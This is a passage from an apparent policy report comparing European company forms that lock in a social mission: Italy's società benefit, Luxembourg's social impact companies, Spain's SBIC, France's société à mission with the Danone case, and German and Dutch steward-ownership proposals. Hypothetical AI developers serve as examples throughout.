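Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), also enforces the rules on misleading advertising and unfair treatment of consumers. Under paragraph 384, these rules apply to a società benefit that does not pursue its common benefit. The reasoning is that customers may choose a company because it is a società benefit, so a company that adopts the name and ignores its aims misleads them and takes business from honest competitors.

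This solution was also cheap, because AGCM already had investigators and the power to impose fines, and Parliament told it to do the new work with its existing resources. But the authority's expertise and powers are aimed at deception, which overlaps only partly with neglect of a mission.

In February 2023, for example, AGCM opened an investigation into Fileni, one of Italy's largest poultry producers and a società benefit, after complaints from the consumer association Codacons and others. On its website, Fileni had stated that it grew the raw materials for its organic feed, looked after more than 12,000 hectares of Italian land and fed its animals "100% Italian" food. According to AGCM's decision, *PS12496* (2024), Fileni farmed between 100 and 500 hectares itself and relied on contracts with other farmers for the rest. In 2022 it also bought some of its organic cereals and plant proteins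 abroad. Fileni blamed drought and the war in Ukraine, and said it had neglected to update its website while it concentrated on finding supplies.

AGCM fined Fileni €100,000 in January 2024. It held that Fileni's size, experience and benefit status all called for greater care, since its charter required it to act transparently. The fine was about 0.02% of Fileni's 2022 revenue. AGCM set the fine low because it could prove only a short violation, from 13 February to March 2023.

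AGCM fined Fileni under two articles of the Consumer Code that cover every business, not for neglecting its common benefit, so an ordinary chicken producer with the same website would also have broken the law. Benefit status made the breach more serious, though the decision does not show how much it added to the fine.

The investigation also covered Fileni's statements that it had offset all its direct carbon emissions. AGCM found only that, for the time being, it lacked enough evidence to call these statements misleading, partly because some of them plainly described goals for the future. RPLT's *Green claims, sustainability, and misleading messages*, a law firm's comment on the case, overstates this finding when it reports that AGCM deemed the claims "correct and truthful".

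During the investigation, Fileni removed its 2021 sustainability report from its website. By Fileni's count, five users had downloaded the report in a year. It explained the data in the impact report that the law requires. A company that fears a case over its public statements can reduce the risk by improving its conduct or by publishing less.

Suppose an Italian AI developer has promised in its charter to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. If it advertises tests that it never ran, AGCM can act without showing that anyone suffered harm, because a practice is unlawful if it is capable of misleading people. If the developer stops testing and advertises nothing, AGCM would have to rely on the benefit status alone and decide whether the company had given up its aim, which it did not have to do in Fileni's case.

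The penalties could be serious for a small developer. Since 2023, fines for unfair practices have ranged from €5,000 to €10 million, and AGCM can suspend a company's business for up to thirty days if the company repeatedly disobeys an order. But AGCM cannot run the tests itself or replace the directors.

### How many there are and how they perform

Italy had about 400 società benefit at the end of 2019 and more than 3,600 at the end of 2023, according to the *Ricerca Nazionale sulle Società Benefit 2024* (2024). The latest release in the same series, Università di Padova's *Società Benefit in Italia* (2026), counts 5,540 at the end of 2025, with about 241,000 employees. Imprenditoria Femminile, the chambers of commerce's site on women in business, gives 5,747 for the same date. An exact count is difficult because companies do not have to use the label in their names.

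The research series compares these companies with others of similar size in the same broad sector. The median società benefit grew faster between 2022 and 2024 on every financial measure in the release.

| Growth, 2022 to 2024 | Società benefit | Comparable companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14.6% | 5.3% |
| Value added | 19.7% | 12.6% |
| Labour costs | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| Gross operating profit | 16.2% | 10.5% |

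They also paid about €3,000 more per worker in 2024, and 63% of them had added staff since 2022, 15 percentage points more than in the comparison group.

None of this shows that the status was the cause. The selection problem in the Danish foundation studies arises here too, because a company already growing has money for lawyers and wants to attract staff, so it may be more likely to convert. A better study would follow companies from before they converted and compare them with similar companies that converted later. Location may also matter. Nearly a third of società benefit are in Lombardy, the region around Milan, where wages are high, and the release mentions matching by size and sector but not by region.

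Some of the researchers' partners have an interest in the results. Nativa, a consultancy that helps companies become more sustainable, campaigned for the Italian law and later for similar laws in Spain and several Latin American countries. Assobenefit represents società benefit. The other partners include the research department of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, the University of Padua and InfoCamere, which runs Italy's business register, so the accounting figures are probably sound. The opinion data are weaker. Università di Padova (2025), an earlier release, reports that employees were satisfied with the change in 76% of cases, but the companies answered on their employees' behalf.

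The most useful figure for studying companies' missions would be the share that publish the required impact report. The March 2026 release covers turnover, wages and the age of board members, but not that share. InfoCamere should be able to calculate it, because companies attach the report to the accounts they file with the register. Without this figure, it is hard to know whether Italy has avoided the low reporting rates that Murray found among early US benefit corporations.

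### Benefit washing

Rocca, Veneziani and colleagues (2026), in *Benefit Corporations*, surveyed 118 Italian companies and found some grounds for concern that companies will use benefit status to look better than they are. The companies had converted mainly to strengthen trust among staff, customers and other groups. Their disclosure of impact was uneven, which leaves room for "benefit washing" and for reports that include only flattering results. Rocca and colleagues call for common metrics, tighter oversight and sanctions.

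Wanting to be trusted does not distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones, and the status is cheap to obtain. The largest cost of conversion in the survey was amending the charter.

Supporters of the form think that publicity can achieve much of what a regulator would. In *Le società benefit*, written for the Italian accountancy profession's foundation when the law was new, Castellani, De Rossi and Rampa (2016) acknowledged that the form imposed reporting burdens without offering incentives, but thought that a mark of transparency could benefit a company's reputation. The lack of incentives arguably helps the supporters' case, because nobody will adopt the status just for a tax break. A written aim and a yearly report also give journalists and campaigners something to check. RPLT adds that, after Fileni, a società benefit can expect authorities to demand more of it than of its competitors.

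This answer is fairly convincing for claims outsiders can test. AGCM could ask where Fileni's chicken feed came from, and the company's admissions settled the matter. An AI developer's safety work is much harder to observe. A developer could run a hundred easy tests, omit the one that matters and report the results accurately. Common metrics of the kind Rocca and colleagues want would help if competent people chose them. Their survey cannot show how common abuse is, and one fine for misleading advertising among several thousand companies does not show that it is rare.

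### Luxembourg's two kinds of share

In Luxembourg a company needs approval from the minister responsible for the social economy, currently the labour minister, before it can call itself a *société d'impact sociétal* (SIS), or social impact company. The minister first consults an advisory commission. The *Loi du 12 décembre 2016 portant création des sociétés d'impact sociétal* (version consolidated by the law firm Arendt & Medernach, 2021) requires a precise statement of the company's social purpose in the charter, together with performance indicators for verifying whether the company has achieved it.

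The share capital consists of impact shares and, if the founders wish, performance shares. Impact shares never earn dividends, and the profit allocated to them stays in the business. Performance shares can earn dividends, but only for a year in which the company met its indicators. Impact shares must always make up at least half of the capital. A shareholder can convert performance shares into impact shares but not back.

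Suppose a foundation buys €50 million of impact shares in a new company and investors buy €50 million of performance shares. If the company makes a profit of €20 million, the investors can receive up to €10 million if it has met its indicators, and nothing if it has missed them. A British community interest company can pay out only 35% of its profits, but its dividends do not depend on whether it has achieved its aims.

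Linking dividends to results gives investors a reason to care about the mission, as few of the other forms do, but it also gives them a reason to prefer easy indicators. The company writes the impact report itself, and its shareholders approve it at the annual meeting. *How to get started?* (2026), a guide for founders from Luxembourg's Ministry of Labour, states that companies with turnover or net assets above €1 million must use an approved auditor, but the auditor certifies compliance with the financial rules, not the results of the indicators. Ministry officials therefore have to catch targets that are too easy.

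Two more rules stop owners from taking money out in other ways. No employee may earn more than six times the minimum wage, or roughly €200,000 a year. The company also may not borrow from its shareholders, who could otherwise collect high interest instead of dividends, and any such loan is void.

Luxembourg protects a company's purpose much more strongly than Italy does. Shareholders cannot change the purpose or the indicators without the minister's prior approval. The minister must withdraw approval from a company that no longer meets the conditions, and the company must then close. The ministry's guide describes the dissolution as automatic, but under the law a court orders it at the public prosecutor's request. Any surplus goes to another SIS with a similar purpose, to a Luxembourg foundation or to a nonprofit association that the state recognises as serving the public. Owners therefore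 gain little by deliberately losing approval.

The law gives impact shares and performance shares different rights to profit but leaves their voting rights to ordinary company law and the charter. A buyer could therefore acquire control, appoint new directors and pursue the same purpose with less enthusiasm. This might conflict with another condition, that the company be fully able to choose its own leaders and organise its own work, but it is unclear how strictly a minister would apply that condition to a subsidiary like DeepMind.

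An AI developer may not qualify. Unless it supports vulnerable people, its main purpose must be on a list that includes social cohesion, reducing health and economic inequalities, gender equality, the environment, culture and training. A company that builds AI tutors for poor children should qualify, but one whose mission is to prevent catastrophic AI accidents fits no obvious category. The pay cap would make it hard to hire leading AI researchers, and a cloud provider that held shares could not lend the company money for computing power.

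The form suits small social businesses better, and companies with only impact shares are exempt from corporate income tax, municipal business tax and wealth tax. Chronicle.lu's *New Luxembourg Association Dedicated to Impact Economy* (2025) reports the launch of the SIS association, Entrepreneurs d'Impact Luxembourg, which says the number of SIS has doubled every year since 2022. The association also says its "Impact Luxembourg" label protects against greenwashing. It decides which SIS may use the label, so it is vouching for its own sector, but every applicant has already had to satisfy the ministry, whereas an Italian company can start using the letters SB without anyone's approval.

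### Spain's unfinished form

Spain recognised the *sociedad de beneficio e interés común* (SBIC), or company of benefit and common interest, in a single provision of Law 18/2022, which came into force in October 2022. A company with share capital can adopt the status by committing in its charter to create a positive social and environmental impact, to be more transparent and accountable about that impact, and to take the relevant interest groups into account in its decisions.

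The provision leaves the criteria for validating an SBIC, and the method of verifying its performance, to government regulations. If those regulations required a competent outsider to examine each company's results, Spain would have a check that Italy lacks. *Reflections on the spanish common interest and benefit companies* (Afonso Bellod, 2024) reports that the regulations had still not appeared almost two years after the law was passed, and it is unclear whether the government has issued them since.

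In April 2026, Spain adopted a wide-ranging law to promote the social economy, which gave parliament an opportunity to return to the subject. CEOE Cantabria's *Novedades en relación con la economía social* (2026), an employers' summary, describes the law as essentially an amendment of four existing laws, including the one on cooperatives. A reform of the social economy need not affect SBICs. González Sánchez, a professor of commercial law, points out that the 2022 law does not class SBICs as social enterprises and that they do not fully fit the principles of that category.

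Without the regulations, the status adds little to what a Spanish company can already put in its charter. Founders can state a mission and promise to report on it, but no official verifies the reports, and the provision names no authority to act if the company breaks its promise. Spanish founders who want a firmer commitment have to draft it themselves, by requiring a large majority to change the purpose and perhaps giving an outside shareholder a veto.

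## France's société à mission, from 2019

A French company that calls itself a *société à mission* must put social and environmental objectives in its charter, and an accredited organisation must regularly examine whether it has met them. The law itself requires this outside check, which Spain left to later regulations, so outsiders are more likely than in Italy to learn that a company has neglected its mission. In other respects the status resembles Italy's. The company keeps its legal form, pays dividends as before and can drop the mission by amending its charter. The only sanction in the law itself is losing the right to use the name *société à mission*.

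### Three levels of commitment

The PACTE law of 22 May 2019, a statute on the growth and transformation of businesses, created the société à mission status. The law sets out three levels of commitment, and each company chooses how far to go beyond the first.

The first level, Article 1833 of the Civil Code, binds every company in France. It now requires managers to run a company in its own interest while taking into consideration the social and environmental stakes of its activity. These few words changed the rules for millions of legal persons at once, as Dondero points out in *Le droit français des sociétés depuis la loi PACTE* (2023). Like British directors under section 172, French directors only have to consider wider interests and may then decide against them. An AI developer's board that discussed the electricity use of a new model and approved it anyway would probably have complied.

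At the second level, which is optional, Article 1835 lets a company state a *raison d'être* in its charter, meaning the principles it adopts and intends to spend resources on. *Business-to-Mission Status*, from the French government's business guide Service-Public.fr, gives the example of a textile company that wants to replace plastic and disposable products with environmentally friendly fabrics. The statement can guide decisions, but at this level nobody has to measure whether the company follows it.

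The société à mission is the third level, set out in articles L210-10 to L210-12 of the Commercial Code. It was not in the government's original bill, according to La Machine à sens, a newsletter and consultancy on mission-driven companies. Members of the National Assembly added it, at first with a mild sanction. Under Dubost and Lescure's *Amendement n° 2422* (September 2018), a company risked losing the name only if its monitoring committee had neglected its duties for two years running. Dubost's *Amendement n° 1061* redrafted the provisions in March 2019. A company can now also lose the name for missing its objectives, even if its committee does its job.

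### Five conditions for using the name

Article L210-10, which French Business Law reproduces in English, sets five conditions. The first two require the charter to state a raison d'être and at least one social or environmental objective that the company will pursue in the course of its business.

An imaginary AI developer with 200 employees might have the raison d'être of making AI that people can safely rely on, and the objective of publishing safety test results before every major release. According to Service-Public.fr, objectives must be precise enough to evaluate. This one is, because anyone can compare the publication date with the release date. French law has no list of acceptable aims, so preventing AI accidents should count as a social objective, although it fits none of the categories in Luxembourg's law.

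The third condition is a mission committee, whose only job is to monitor the mission. It must be separate from the board and include at least one employee. It can carry out any check it thinks necessary, and the company must give it the documents it needs. Each year it reports to the shareholders' meeting that approves the accounts. The law does not require outside members, and the charter specifies who appoints the committee and for how long. The committee has no statutory power to block a decision. A company with fewer than 50 employees can instead appoint a single mission officer, who may be an employee, provided they have a real job there.

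Fourth, an independent organisation must verify whether the company has met its objectives. Fifth, the company must declare its status to the clerk of the commercial court, who checks that the charter meets the first three conditions and publishes the declaration in the companies register. In practice the declaration comes before the verification, because the timetable for verification runs from the date of publication.

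| | 50 or more permanent employees | Fewer than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors the mission | Committee | Committee or one officer |
| First verification | Within 18 months | Within 24 months |
| Later verifications | At least every two years | Every two years, or three at the company's request |

A company can therefore call itself a société à mission for 18 months, or two years if it is small, before any outsider examines its conduct.

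### What the verifier checks

The verifier works much like a financial auditor. According to French Business Law's *Article R210-21 of the French Commercial code*, it needs accreditation from the French Accreditation Committee or an equivalent European body and must follow conflict-of-interest rules. The company's management chooses the verifier unless the charter gives someone else that right. The first appointment can last up to six financial years, and renewals can extend the total to twelve.

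The verifier can see all the company's relevant documents and visit its premises. It then issues an opinion that describes the checks it made and states whether the company is meeting its objectives. If it finds that the company missed an objective, or if it cannot reach a conclusion, it must explain why. The company attaches the opinion to the committee's report and keeps it on its website for at least five years.

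Verification in France is an improvement on Italy, where the company assesses itself, and on Luxembourg, where the auditor certifies only the finances. But neither the verifier nor the clerk assesses whether the objectives are worthwhile. La Machine à sens concludes that the system depends on companies' good faith, because a company can adopt the status with a vague raison d'être and unambitious objectives.

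A verifier could easily confirm that the imaginary developer published its test results before each release. But judging whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model takes expertise in AI, which an organisation that mostly verifies factories and consultancies may not have. The founders could reduce both problems in the charter by writing an objective that requires tests to meet a named outside standard, and by letting a university or safety institute choose the verifier.

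### Losing the name

The sanction is a court order to stop using the words "société à mission". Under Article L210-11 of the French Commercial Code, the public prosecutor or any interested person can request one if the company fails any of the five conditions or if the verifier concludes that it has missed any objective. The request goes to the president of the court in summary proceedings, which are a fast procedure. The order covers all the company's documents and websites, and the court can add a penalty that grows until the company complies.

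An "interested person" may be a competitor or an employee, according to Service-Public.fr. French law therefore gives standing to far more people than Delaware's statute does, including people who own no shares. An association that campaigns for AI safety might also qualify if it persuaded the court that it had a sufficient interest.

If any court since 2019 has ordered a company to stop calling itself a société à mission, the order has attracted very little notice. Good behaviour is not the only plausible explanation. The claimant would pay a lawyer and win no money, and a company that expects to lose can give up the name first. The threat of an order may still matter to a company that uses its status to attract customers or staff.

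An order would only remove the name "société à mission" from the company's papers. The mission would stay in the charter, and the directors would still have to respect the purpose clause until the shareholders amended it.

The rule gives a company that values the name a reason to set easier objectives, even if its managers are sincere. The 50 missions that La Machine à sens analysed had four objectives on average. If a company has an 80% chance of meeting each of four objectives, and the chances are independent, it will meet all of them only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). With easier objectives that each have a 95% chance, the figure rises to 81%.

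The Communauté des entreprises à mission, the association that promotes the status, wants companies to have time to correct course after a failed verification, according to Mediatico's *Sociétés à mission* (2026). That seems reasonable for a company that narrowly missed a hard target. But the extra time should have a limit, or a company could miss the same objective at every verification and still keep the name.

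### Contracts and claims for damages

A breach of the mission generally does not invalidate the company's contracts. If the imaginary developer licenses a new model to a bank without publishing test results, the bank can keep using the model and the developer can keep the money. French company law mostly protects outsiders from limits that a charter places on managers, because customers could hardly do business if they had to study each supplier's charter before buying.

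Lawyers have debated whether a court could annul a company's decisions for ignoring the wider interests in article 1833. *Les innovations de la Loi Pacte sur le régime de la sanction* (Bouteille, 2021) lists annulment among the possible sanctions. However, article 1844-10 of the Civil Code expressly excludes a breach of the duty to consider those interests from the grounds for annulment. Parliament evidently did not want every decision that harmed the environment to end up in court.

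Ignoring the mission clause puts directors at more risk than it does the company's contracts. The government's guide warns that a company that ignores the clause may have to pay damages, and that its officers may have to pay damages too or lose their posts. Devouge and Boussadia (2025), in *Corporate Governance 2025*, a guide by practising lawyers, likewise expect that a breach could lead to claims against both the company and its officers. Neither guide says that a claim will be easy to win, and a claimant still has to prove a fault, a loss and a causal link between them.

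A French director who violates the charter can be liable to the company, and a single shareholder can bring the claim on the company's behalf. Standing is harder to establish in Delaware and in Italian joint-stock companies. But the claim requires a loss to the company, and a developer that skips its safety tests and releases its model early may well earn more, so it has nothing to claim unless something goes wrong later. French courts usually hold directors personally liable to outsiders only for a serious and deliberate fault that is incompatible with the normal performance of their duties.

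### Danone

The form's most famous test came within a year of a listed company first adopting it. On 26 June 2020 the food group Danone adopted the status with more than 99% support at its annual meeting, according to its *Annual General Meeting of June 26, 2020* (2020). Its charter now commits it to bringing health through food to as many people as possible, with objectives on health, the environment, social questions and inclusion. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive at the time, was a well-known advocate of more sustainable business.

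In January 2021 Bluebell Capital Partners, a London investment fund with less than 5% of the shares, began to criticise Danone's performance. The share price had risen only 3% since Faber took over in October 2014, and the business school IMD notes that Danone compared badly with rivals such as Nestlé and Unilever. White and Barzic reported in *Danone board ousts boss Faber after activist pressure* (2021) that Danone's sales and margins had also grown more slowly than those of some competitors.

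Danone first tried a compromise, announcing at the start of March that Faber would step down as chief executive but stay on as chairman, according to the trade publication Just Food. This did not satisfy the critics, and on 14 March the board voted to remove him as chairman as well. Gilles Schnepp, who had joined the board in December, replaced him. The critical investors had wanted Schnepp in the post, according to ESM Magazine's *Danone confirms ousting of Faber as chairman and CEO after activist pressure*.

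Nearly all the shareholders voted for a mission, and less than nine months later a campaign by a few of them helped to bring down the executive most closely associated with it. This does not show that the form failed, because article L210-10 leaves the board free to dismiss a chief executive. If having a mission protected executives from dismissal, it would also be hard to hold them to that mission.

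Bluebell's stated complaint was also compatible with the charter. IMD describes it as an objection to Faber's balance between profit and sustainability, not to the sustainability programme itself. After the vote the fund said it expected Schnepp to restore profitable growth while "keeping focus on sustainability". An investor could say this without meaning it, but the company's conduct fits the claim reasonably well. When it announced the change, Danone (2021) reaffirmed its "unique model of a purpose-driven company". When Danone (2021) reported on its shareholders' meeting that April, the mission committee was still in place under its chairman, Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization. In 2026 Danone still presents itself as a société à mission in *Taking our goals from commitment to action*.

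The clause's survival is weaker evidence that the form works than it may seem, because the investors had no reason to delete a mission that had not stopped them from getting what they wanted. A harder test would be a very profitable decision that one of Danone's objectives clearly forbade, and the fight over Faber was not about one.

So the removal shows a limit that the law always had, though it may have surprised people who expected more. La Machine à sens identifies seven reasons for adopting the status, including protecting a company's project when outside investors buy in and after the founder leaves. The status helps with these two aims only to the extent that the new owners respect the charter and leave it unchanged. If an AI developer's chief executive delayed a model for extra safety work, investors could have that person replaced. The successor could then publish the required test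 results, release the model the same week and pass the next verification.

### What mission committees do

*Sociétés à mission. Une étude des comités de mission* (Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain, 2025) is an empirical study from Mines Paris, an engineering school. It concludes that a mission committee, even if it cannot stop a decision, questions whether managers' decisions fit the objectives and encourages managers to reconsider options they had ruled out. The committee thus does more than check performance reports, and its members do not act as representatives of groups such as customers or staff. The same team's *Companies with Multiple Purposes* (2025) also identifies this scrutiny of decisions as the committee's distinctive role.

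*Purpose-oriented oversight* (Levillain, Segrestin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of committee members come from outside the company, meaning they are not its workers, executives or directors. More than half the committees have at least one scientist. *Governing the profit-with-purpose corporation* (Lévêque, Segrestin and Levillain, 2023) found that companies chose members of the first committees with the mission's objectives in mind, so the committees looked quite different from ordinary boards. The independent members in that study combined expertise with a degree of representation, which is slightly at odds with the 2025 paper's conclusion. Perhaps a member can bring in a group's point of view without speaking for the group.

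Levillain and colleagues also argue that a company can drift from its mission even when its owners and managers mean well. Two parts of the mission may conflict, the business model may stop working, or new research may change what counts as responsible conduct. This argument applies to almost every form of mission lock, because people usually blame shareholders for drift and try to remedy it by taking away their votes or profits.

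AI developers often face such conflicts. One that has promised both openness and safety must decide whether to publish a new model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Publishing them lets outside researchers study the model but also lets criminals remove its safeguards. A foundation that owns all the shares would face the same dilemma and might know less about it than the managers do. A committee with a few good scientists could raise the problem during training, when changing course would be easier than after release.

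The argument is persuasive, but it supports giving a company good advisers more than it supports this particular status, because any company can set up an expert committee. The French law also gives the advisers a right to documents and has them appear before the shareholders every year, which makes them somewhat harder to ignore. If the charter lets management choose the advisers, management can replace them as easily as it could without the status.

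The findings show how committees work, but not how often managers change a decision as a result or what those companies would have done without a committee. The researchers are not neutral, since their group at Mines Paris worked on the theory behind such company forms before the law existed. Still, they do not claim a committee is enough. The shareholders' meeting can remove the mission, and Levillain and colleagues acknowledge that the mission may disappear when the company changes hands. They suggest combining the committee with steward ownership, which would protect the mission from a sale.

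### How many companies, and of what size

More than 2,600 companies had adopted the status by November 2026, Mediatico reports, up from just over 2,000 in May 2025. Italy had about twice as many società benefit at the end of 2025. Its law is three years older, but cost probably matters too, because an Italian company does not have to pay an outside verifier.

Most sociétés à mission are small. In a count from March 2022, which La Machine à sens reproduces, 50% were microenterprises, 41% were small or medium-sized, 7% were mid-sized and 2% were large. If those shares still held, about 50 of today's companies would be large, but this is a rough estimate because the total has grown a great deal since 2022. In the same count, 39% of the companies had been founded after 2020, so their founders may have included the mission from the start, which is much easier than asking existing shareholders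 to accept one.

### Evidence from verifiers and surveys

The verifiers' opinions ought to be the best evidence of whether companies keep their promises, but early on many companies did not publish them where they should have. In May 2023 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2023) examined 50 sociétés à mission and found that 56% of the reports it studied did not include the verifier's opinion. It said that companies still complied too rarely with the duty to publish. The committee's report was also hard to find, because companies often merged it with a more general "mission report". However, nearly all the companies had appointed a full committee, including small ones that could have used a single officer.

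The sample was small and most of these companies were new to the status, so compliance may have improved since. But an employee or competitor who wants to go to court cannot easily use an opinion that the company left out of its report. It would also help to know how many opinions are negative. The campaign for a correction period suggests that some companies fail, or at least fear failing.

A larger study appeared on 3 November 2026. The Communauté des entreprises à mission produced it with KPMG and Mines Paris, using about 500 replies to two questionnaires, 40 individual interviews and an analysis of 500 missions, as Carenews describes in *Sociétés à mission* (2026). Mediatico gives the main results:

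| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Missions with an objective directly tied to the company's industry | 68% |
| Companies satisfied with their revenue growth since adopting the status | 81% |
| Companies that say they became more attractive to job applicants | 74% |
| Companies that developed a new product or service as part of the mission | 57% |
| Companies that gave something up for the mission | 38% |

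The figures on revenue and hiring are weak evidence of the status's effect, because the companies assessed themselves, those that regretted the change may not have replied, and a company can be satisfied with its revenue without earning more. The Italian research, by contrast, compared its companies' accounts with those of similar businesses. The headline in Carenews, that the status has little impact on performance, seems fair. That is mildly good news for the form, since many investors worry about the cost.

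The 38% is more interesting, because keeping a promise sometimes means turning down money. Some 24% of respondents had given up a client, and 15% had decided not to sell a product or service. An AI developer that declined to release a profitable model would fall in the second group. But ordinary companies also turn away clients, for instance to protect their reputation. The survey also did not measure how much revenue was at stake, so refusing one small contract counts the same as giving up a best-selling product.

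The first figure in the table means that about a third of the missions have no objective directly tied to the company's industry. A developer with such a mission could do well on it every year without making its models any safer, as under Italy's external standards. In its own sample of 50 companies, La Machine à sens found some missions that were vague or generic and others that merely described the business. It chose the companies partly by readers' votes and partly by the information available, so it does not present them as typical. It judges most companies so far to be sincere, but predicts more opportunists as the status becomes common.

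### Should large companies have to adopt a mission?

In February 2026 the Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2026), a think tank close to the French left, proposed that large companies should have to adopt a mission and debate it at their annual meetings. This would go much further than the PACTE law, which requires every company to consider its social and environmental effects but leaves the mission optional.

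Requiring companies to adopt a mission would fit badly with the French system, which lets each company write its own objectives, select its own committee and, in most cases, choose its own verifier. That freedom works tolerably well for companies that want a mission. Shareholders who did not want one could adopt objectives that the company already meets, and the verifier would have to give a favourable opinion. The yearly debate might still be worth having, because it would force a large AI developer's board to explain its conduct to its investors. To achieve more, the law would have to set requirements for the content of the mission.

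The Communauté des entreprises à mission proposes more modest changes. Besides the correction period, it wants simpler access for small companies and would open the status to more kinds of organisation, including some farming partnerships and state-owned bodies. It also wants public buyers to recognise the status explicitly when they award contracts. A preference in public contracts would make the name more valuable and its loss more serious. It would also attract companies that want the contracts more than the mission, and neither the clerk nor the verifier can currently reject a company because its mission is unambitious.

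## German, Dutch and EU proposals for steward-owned companies, 2020 to 2026

Founders in most of Europe who want steward ownership have to set it up themselves, usually with a foundation or a veto share whose holder will refuse to remove the steward-ownership lock. Since 2020, lawyers and campaigners in Germany and the Netherlands have asked for a company form with the lock built in, which would need neither a foundation nor a veto share. In 2026 the idea reached the European Parliament as a variant of EU Inc., the proposed company form for the whole EU. None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026, and the EU one was in serious trouble.

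### Three German drafts and a framework concept

A group of German legal scholars and lawyers published the first draft of a law for steward-owned companies in 2020. They proposed a variant of the GmbH, the ordinary private limited company, called the *GmbH in Verantwortungseigentum*, or GmbH in responsible ownership. Critics objected that the name implied other owners were irresponsible. The second draft, in 2021, used the more neutral *GmbH mit gebundenem Vermögen*, a GmbH with locked assets. The third, in 2024, proposed a separate legal form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), or company with locked assets.

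GmbH law gives shareholders wide freedom over the charter, so a GmbH with an asset lock that its shareholders could never remove would have been an odd exception. The move to a separate legal form avoided this. A separate form also lets lenders and job applicants see from the company's name that its members cannot withdraw its wealth.

Two German governments have promised a law for steward-owned companies. The 2021 coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Liberals wanted a suitable legal basis for them, provided it left no room for tax avoidance, but collapsed in 2024 without producing one. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats included the GmgV in their 2025 coalition agreement. On 4 March 2026, the responsible ministries presented a framework concept, which sets out what a bill should contain but is not itself a bill.

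The German government plans to create a separate legal form, the GmgV, in which company assets stay locked permanently, according to *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmen sorgt für Kritik*, an article in the haulage trade magazine VerkehrsRundschau. In early November, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), a press release critical of the idea, still described the GmgV as planned. No bill seems to have appeared by December.

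### How a GmgV would work

The 2024 academic draft is more detailed than the political promises. A government bill might keep the draft's permanent lock but change much of the rest.

A GmgV would have members instead of shareholders. The members would hold the votes and would choose new members for their abilities and values, not for the price they offered. A member would have to be a person, or an organisation whose own assets are locked in a similar way. Otherwise an ordinary company could become a member, and its shareholders could sell that company along with its votes in the GmgV.

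Profits would stay in the company, which could invest them, pay its financiers or donate to charity. Members who worked there could draw a normal salary but no dividends. A member who left would get back at most what they had paid in.

Suppose five engineers each pay €20,000 to found an AI company as a GmgV. Fifteen years later the company is worth €500 million and one of them retires. She receives €20,000, whereas a fifth of an ordinary GmbH would have been worth about €100 million. Her successor also pays only €20,000, and so does not have to borrow a large sum and recover it from the company. This is a large part of the form's appeal in Germany, where many owners of medium-sized businesses have no child who wants to take over and would prefer to pass the company to capable employees.

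Under the draft, outside investors could lend the company money or buy a contractual right to part of its profits, but they could not hold both that right and members' votes. They would therefore be in roughly the same position as lenders, though their return could rise when the company did well.

An outside association would check that the company respected the lock. Germany already supervises its cooperatives this way, by requiring each to join an auditing association. Such an association could notice an inflated salary or a loan to a member on suspiciously good terms, but it would have no particular reason to check whether an AI model was safe.

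The members of a GmgV could never remove its asset lock, even by unanimous vote. They could merge the company or change its legal form only if the resulting company had an equivalent lock. If they closed the company, the money left after paying its debts would go to another GmgV or to a charitable foundation.

However, the members could still change the company's mission, unless the founder had locked the purpose clause separately.

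### Is a permanent lock a good idea?

Thorsten Luber, a specialist in business succession, criticises the GmgV's "perpetuity principle" in the November press release. He expects it to reduce flexibility and innovation and make it difficult to raise money. The concern about flexibility is worth taking seriously because founders cannot know what their company will need in fifty years, and the people who then need to change its structure will have agreed to the restriction only by joining the company.

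But members who could remove the lock would be tempted to do so, and the temptation would grow with the company's success. If the five engineers could unlock their company by a unanimous vote, each would gain about €100 million. Also, German law already lets people tie up wealth indefinitely by giving it to a foundation, so the GmgV would extend an existing freedom to people who cannot afford a foundation or do not want one.

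A narrow emergency exception, like the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's, might be a reasonable compromise. The members of a GmgV could sell the business if its survival was at stake, but any surplus from the sale would go to charity, so they would gain nothing by declaring an emergency. This would address the objection about survival while keeping most of the protection against greed.

The tax dispute is about inheritance. If a founder leaves an ordinary company worth €500 million to her daughter, the tax office starts from the value of the shares, although German law has generous exemptions for businesses. A membership in a GmgV would be valued at only the €20,000 the founder paid in. Critics fear that rich families would use the form to keep control of companies for generations without paying inheritance tax. They can point to family foundations, on which Germany levies a substitute inheritance tax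 every 30 years.

Supporters answer that the daughter would inherit votes but no wealth, and that the company would keep paying tax on its profits. This seems right as long as the asset lock works. A family that controls a large company can still give its members well-paid jobs, so the tax question depends partly on how strictly someone checks their salaries. Taxing GmgVs like family foundations would remove the incentive for avoidance, but it would also tax honest companies for an advantage their members did not receive.

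Critics also ask why Germany needs another form when it already has foundations and veto shares. A foundation that owns a company needs its own board, its own money and official recognition, which is a heavy burden for a business with twenty employees. A veto share is cheaper, but the lock then depends on whoever holds the share. The GmgV would add less for a developer that can spend millions on lawyers than for a small company, because the developer can already build most of the same protection.

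### The Dutch principles

The Dutch proposal is at an earlier stage. Draft principles for a steward-owned company appeared in January 2025 as a basis for legislation, but no bill seems to have followed.

A Dutch founder arguably needs a new legal form less than a German one. A *stichting* that issues certificates can already separate votes from profits, though how firmly it does so depends on how the founder drafts the documents. A statutory form would give investors and employees the same guarantees in every company that used it.

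Dutch supporters have also taken their case to the EU. We Are Stewards and Finexus, the policy hub of the Sustainable Finance Lab, belong to the European Ownership coalition, alongside the German association Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum. More than 350 entrepreneurs and investors in 17 countries had backed the coalition by July 2026, according to *Will you be able to mission-lock your company*, an article in the social enterprise magazine Pioneers Post.

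### A European company without the option

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, then each adopt a position and negotiate a common text. Parliament can also ask the Commission for a proposal, and it requested one for a new type of company before EU Inc. existed.

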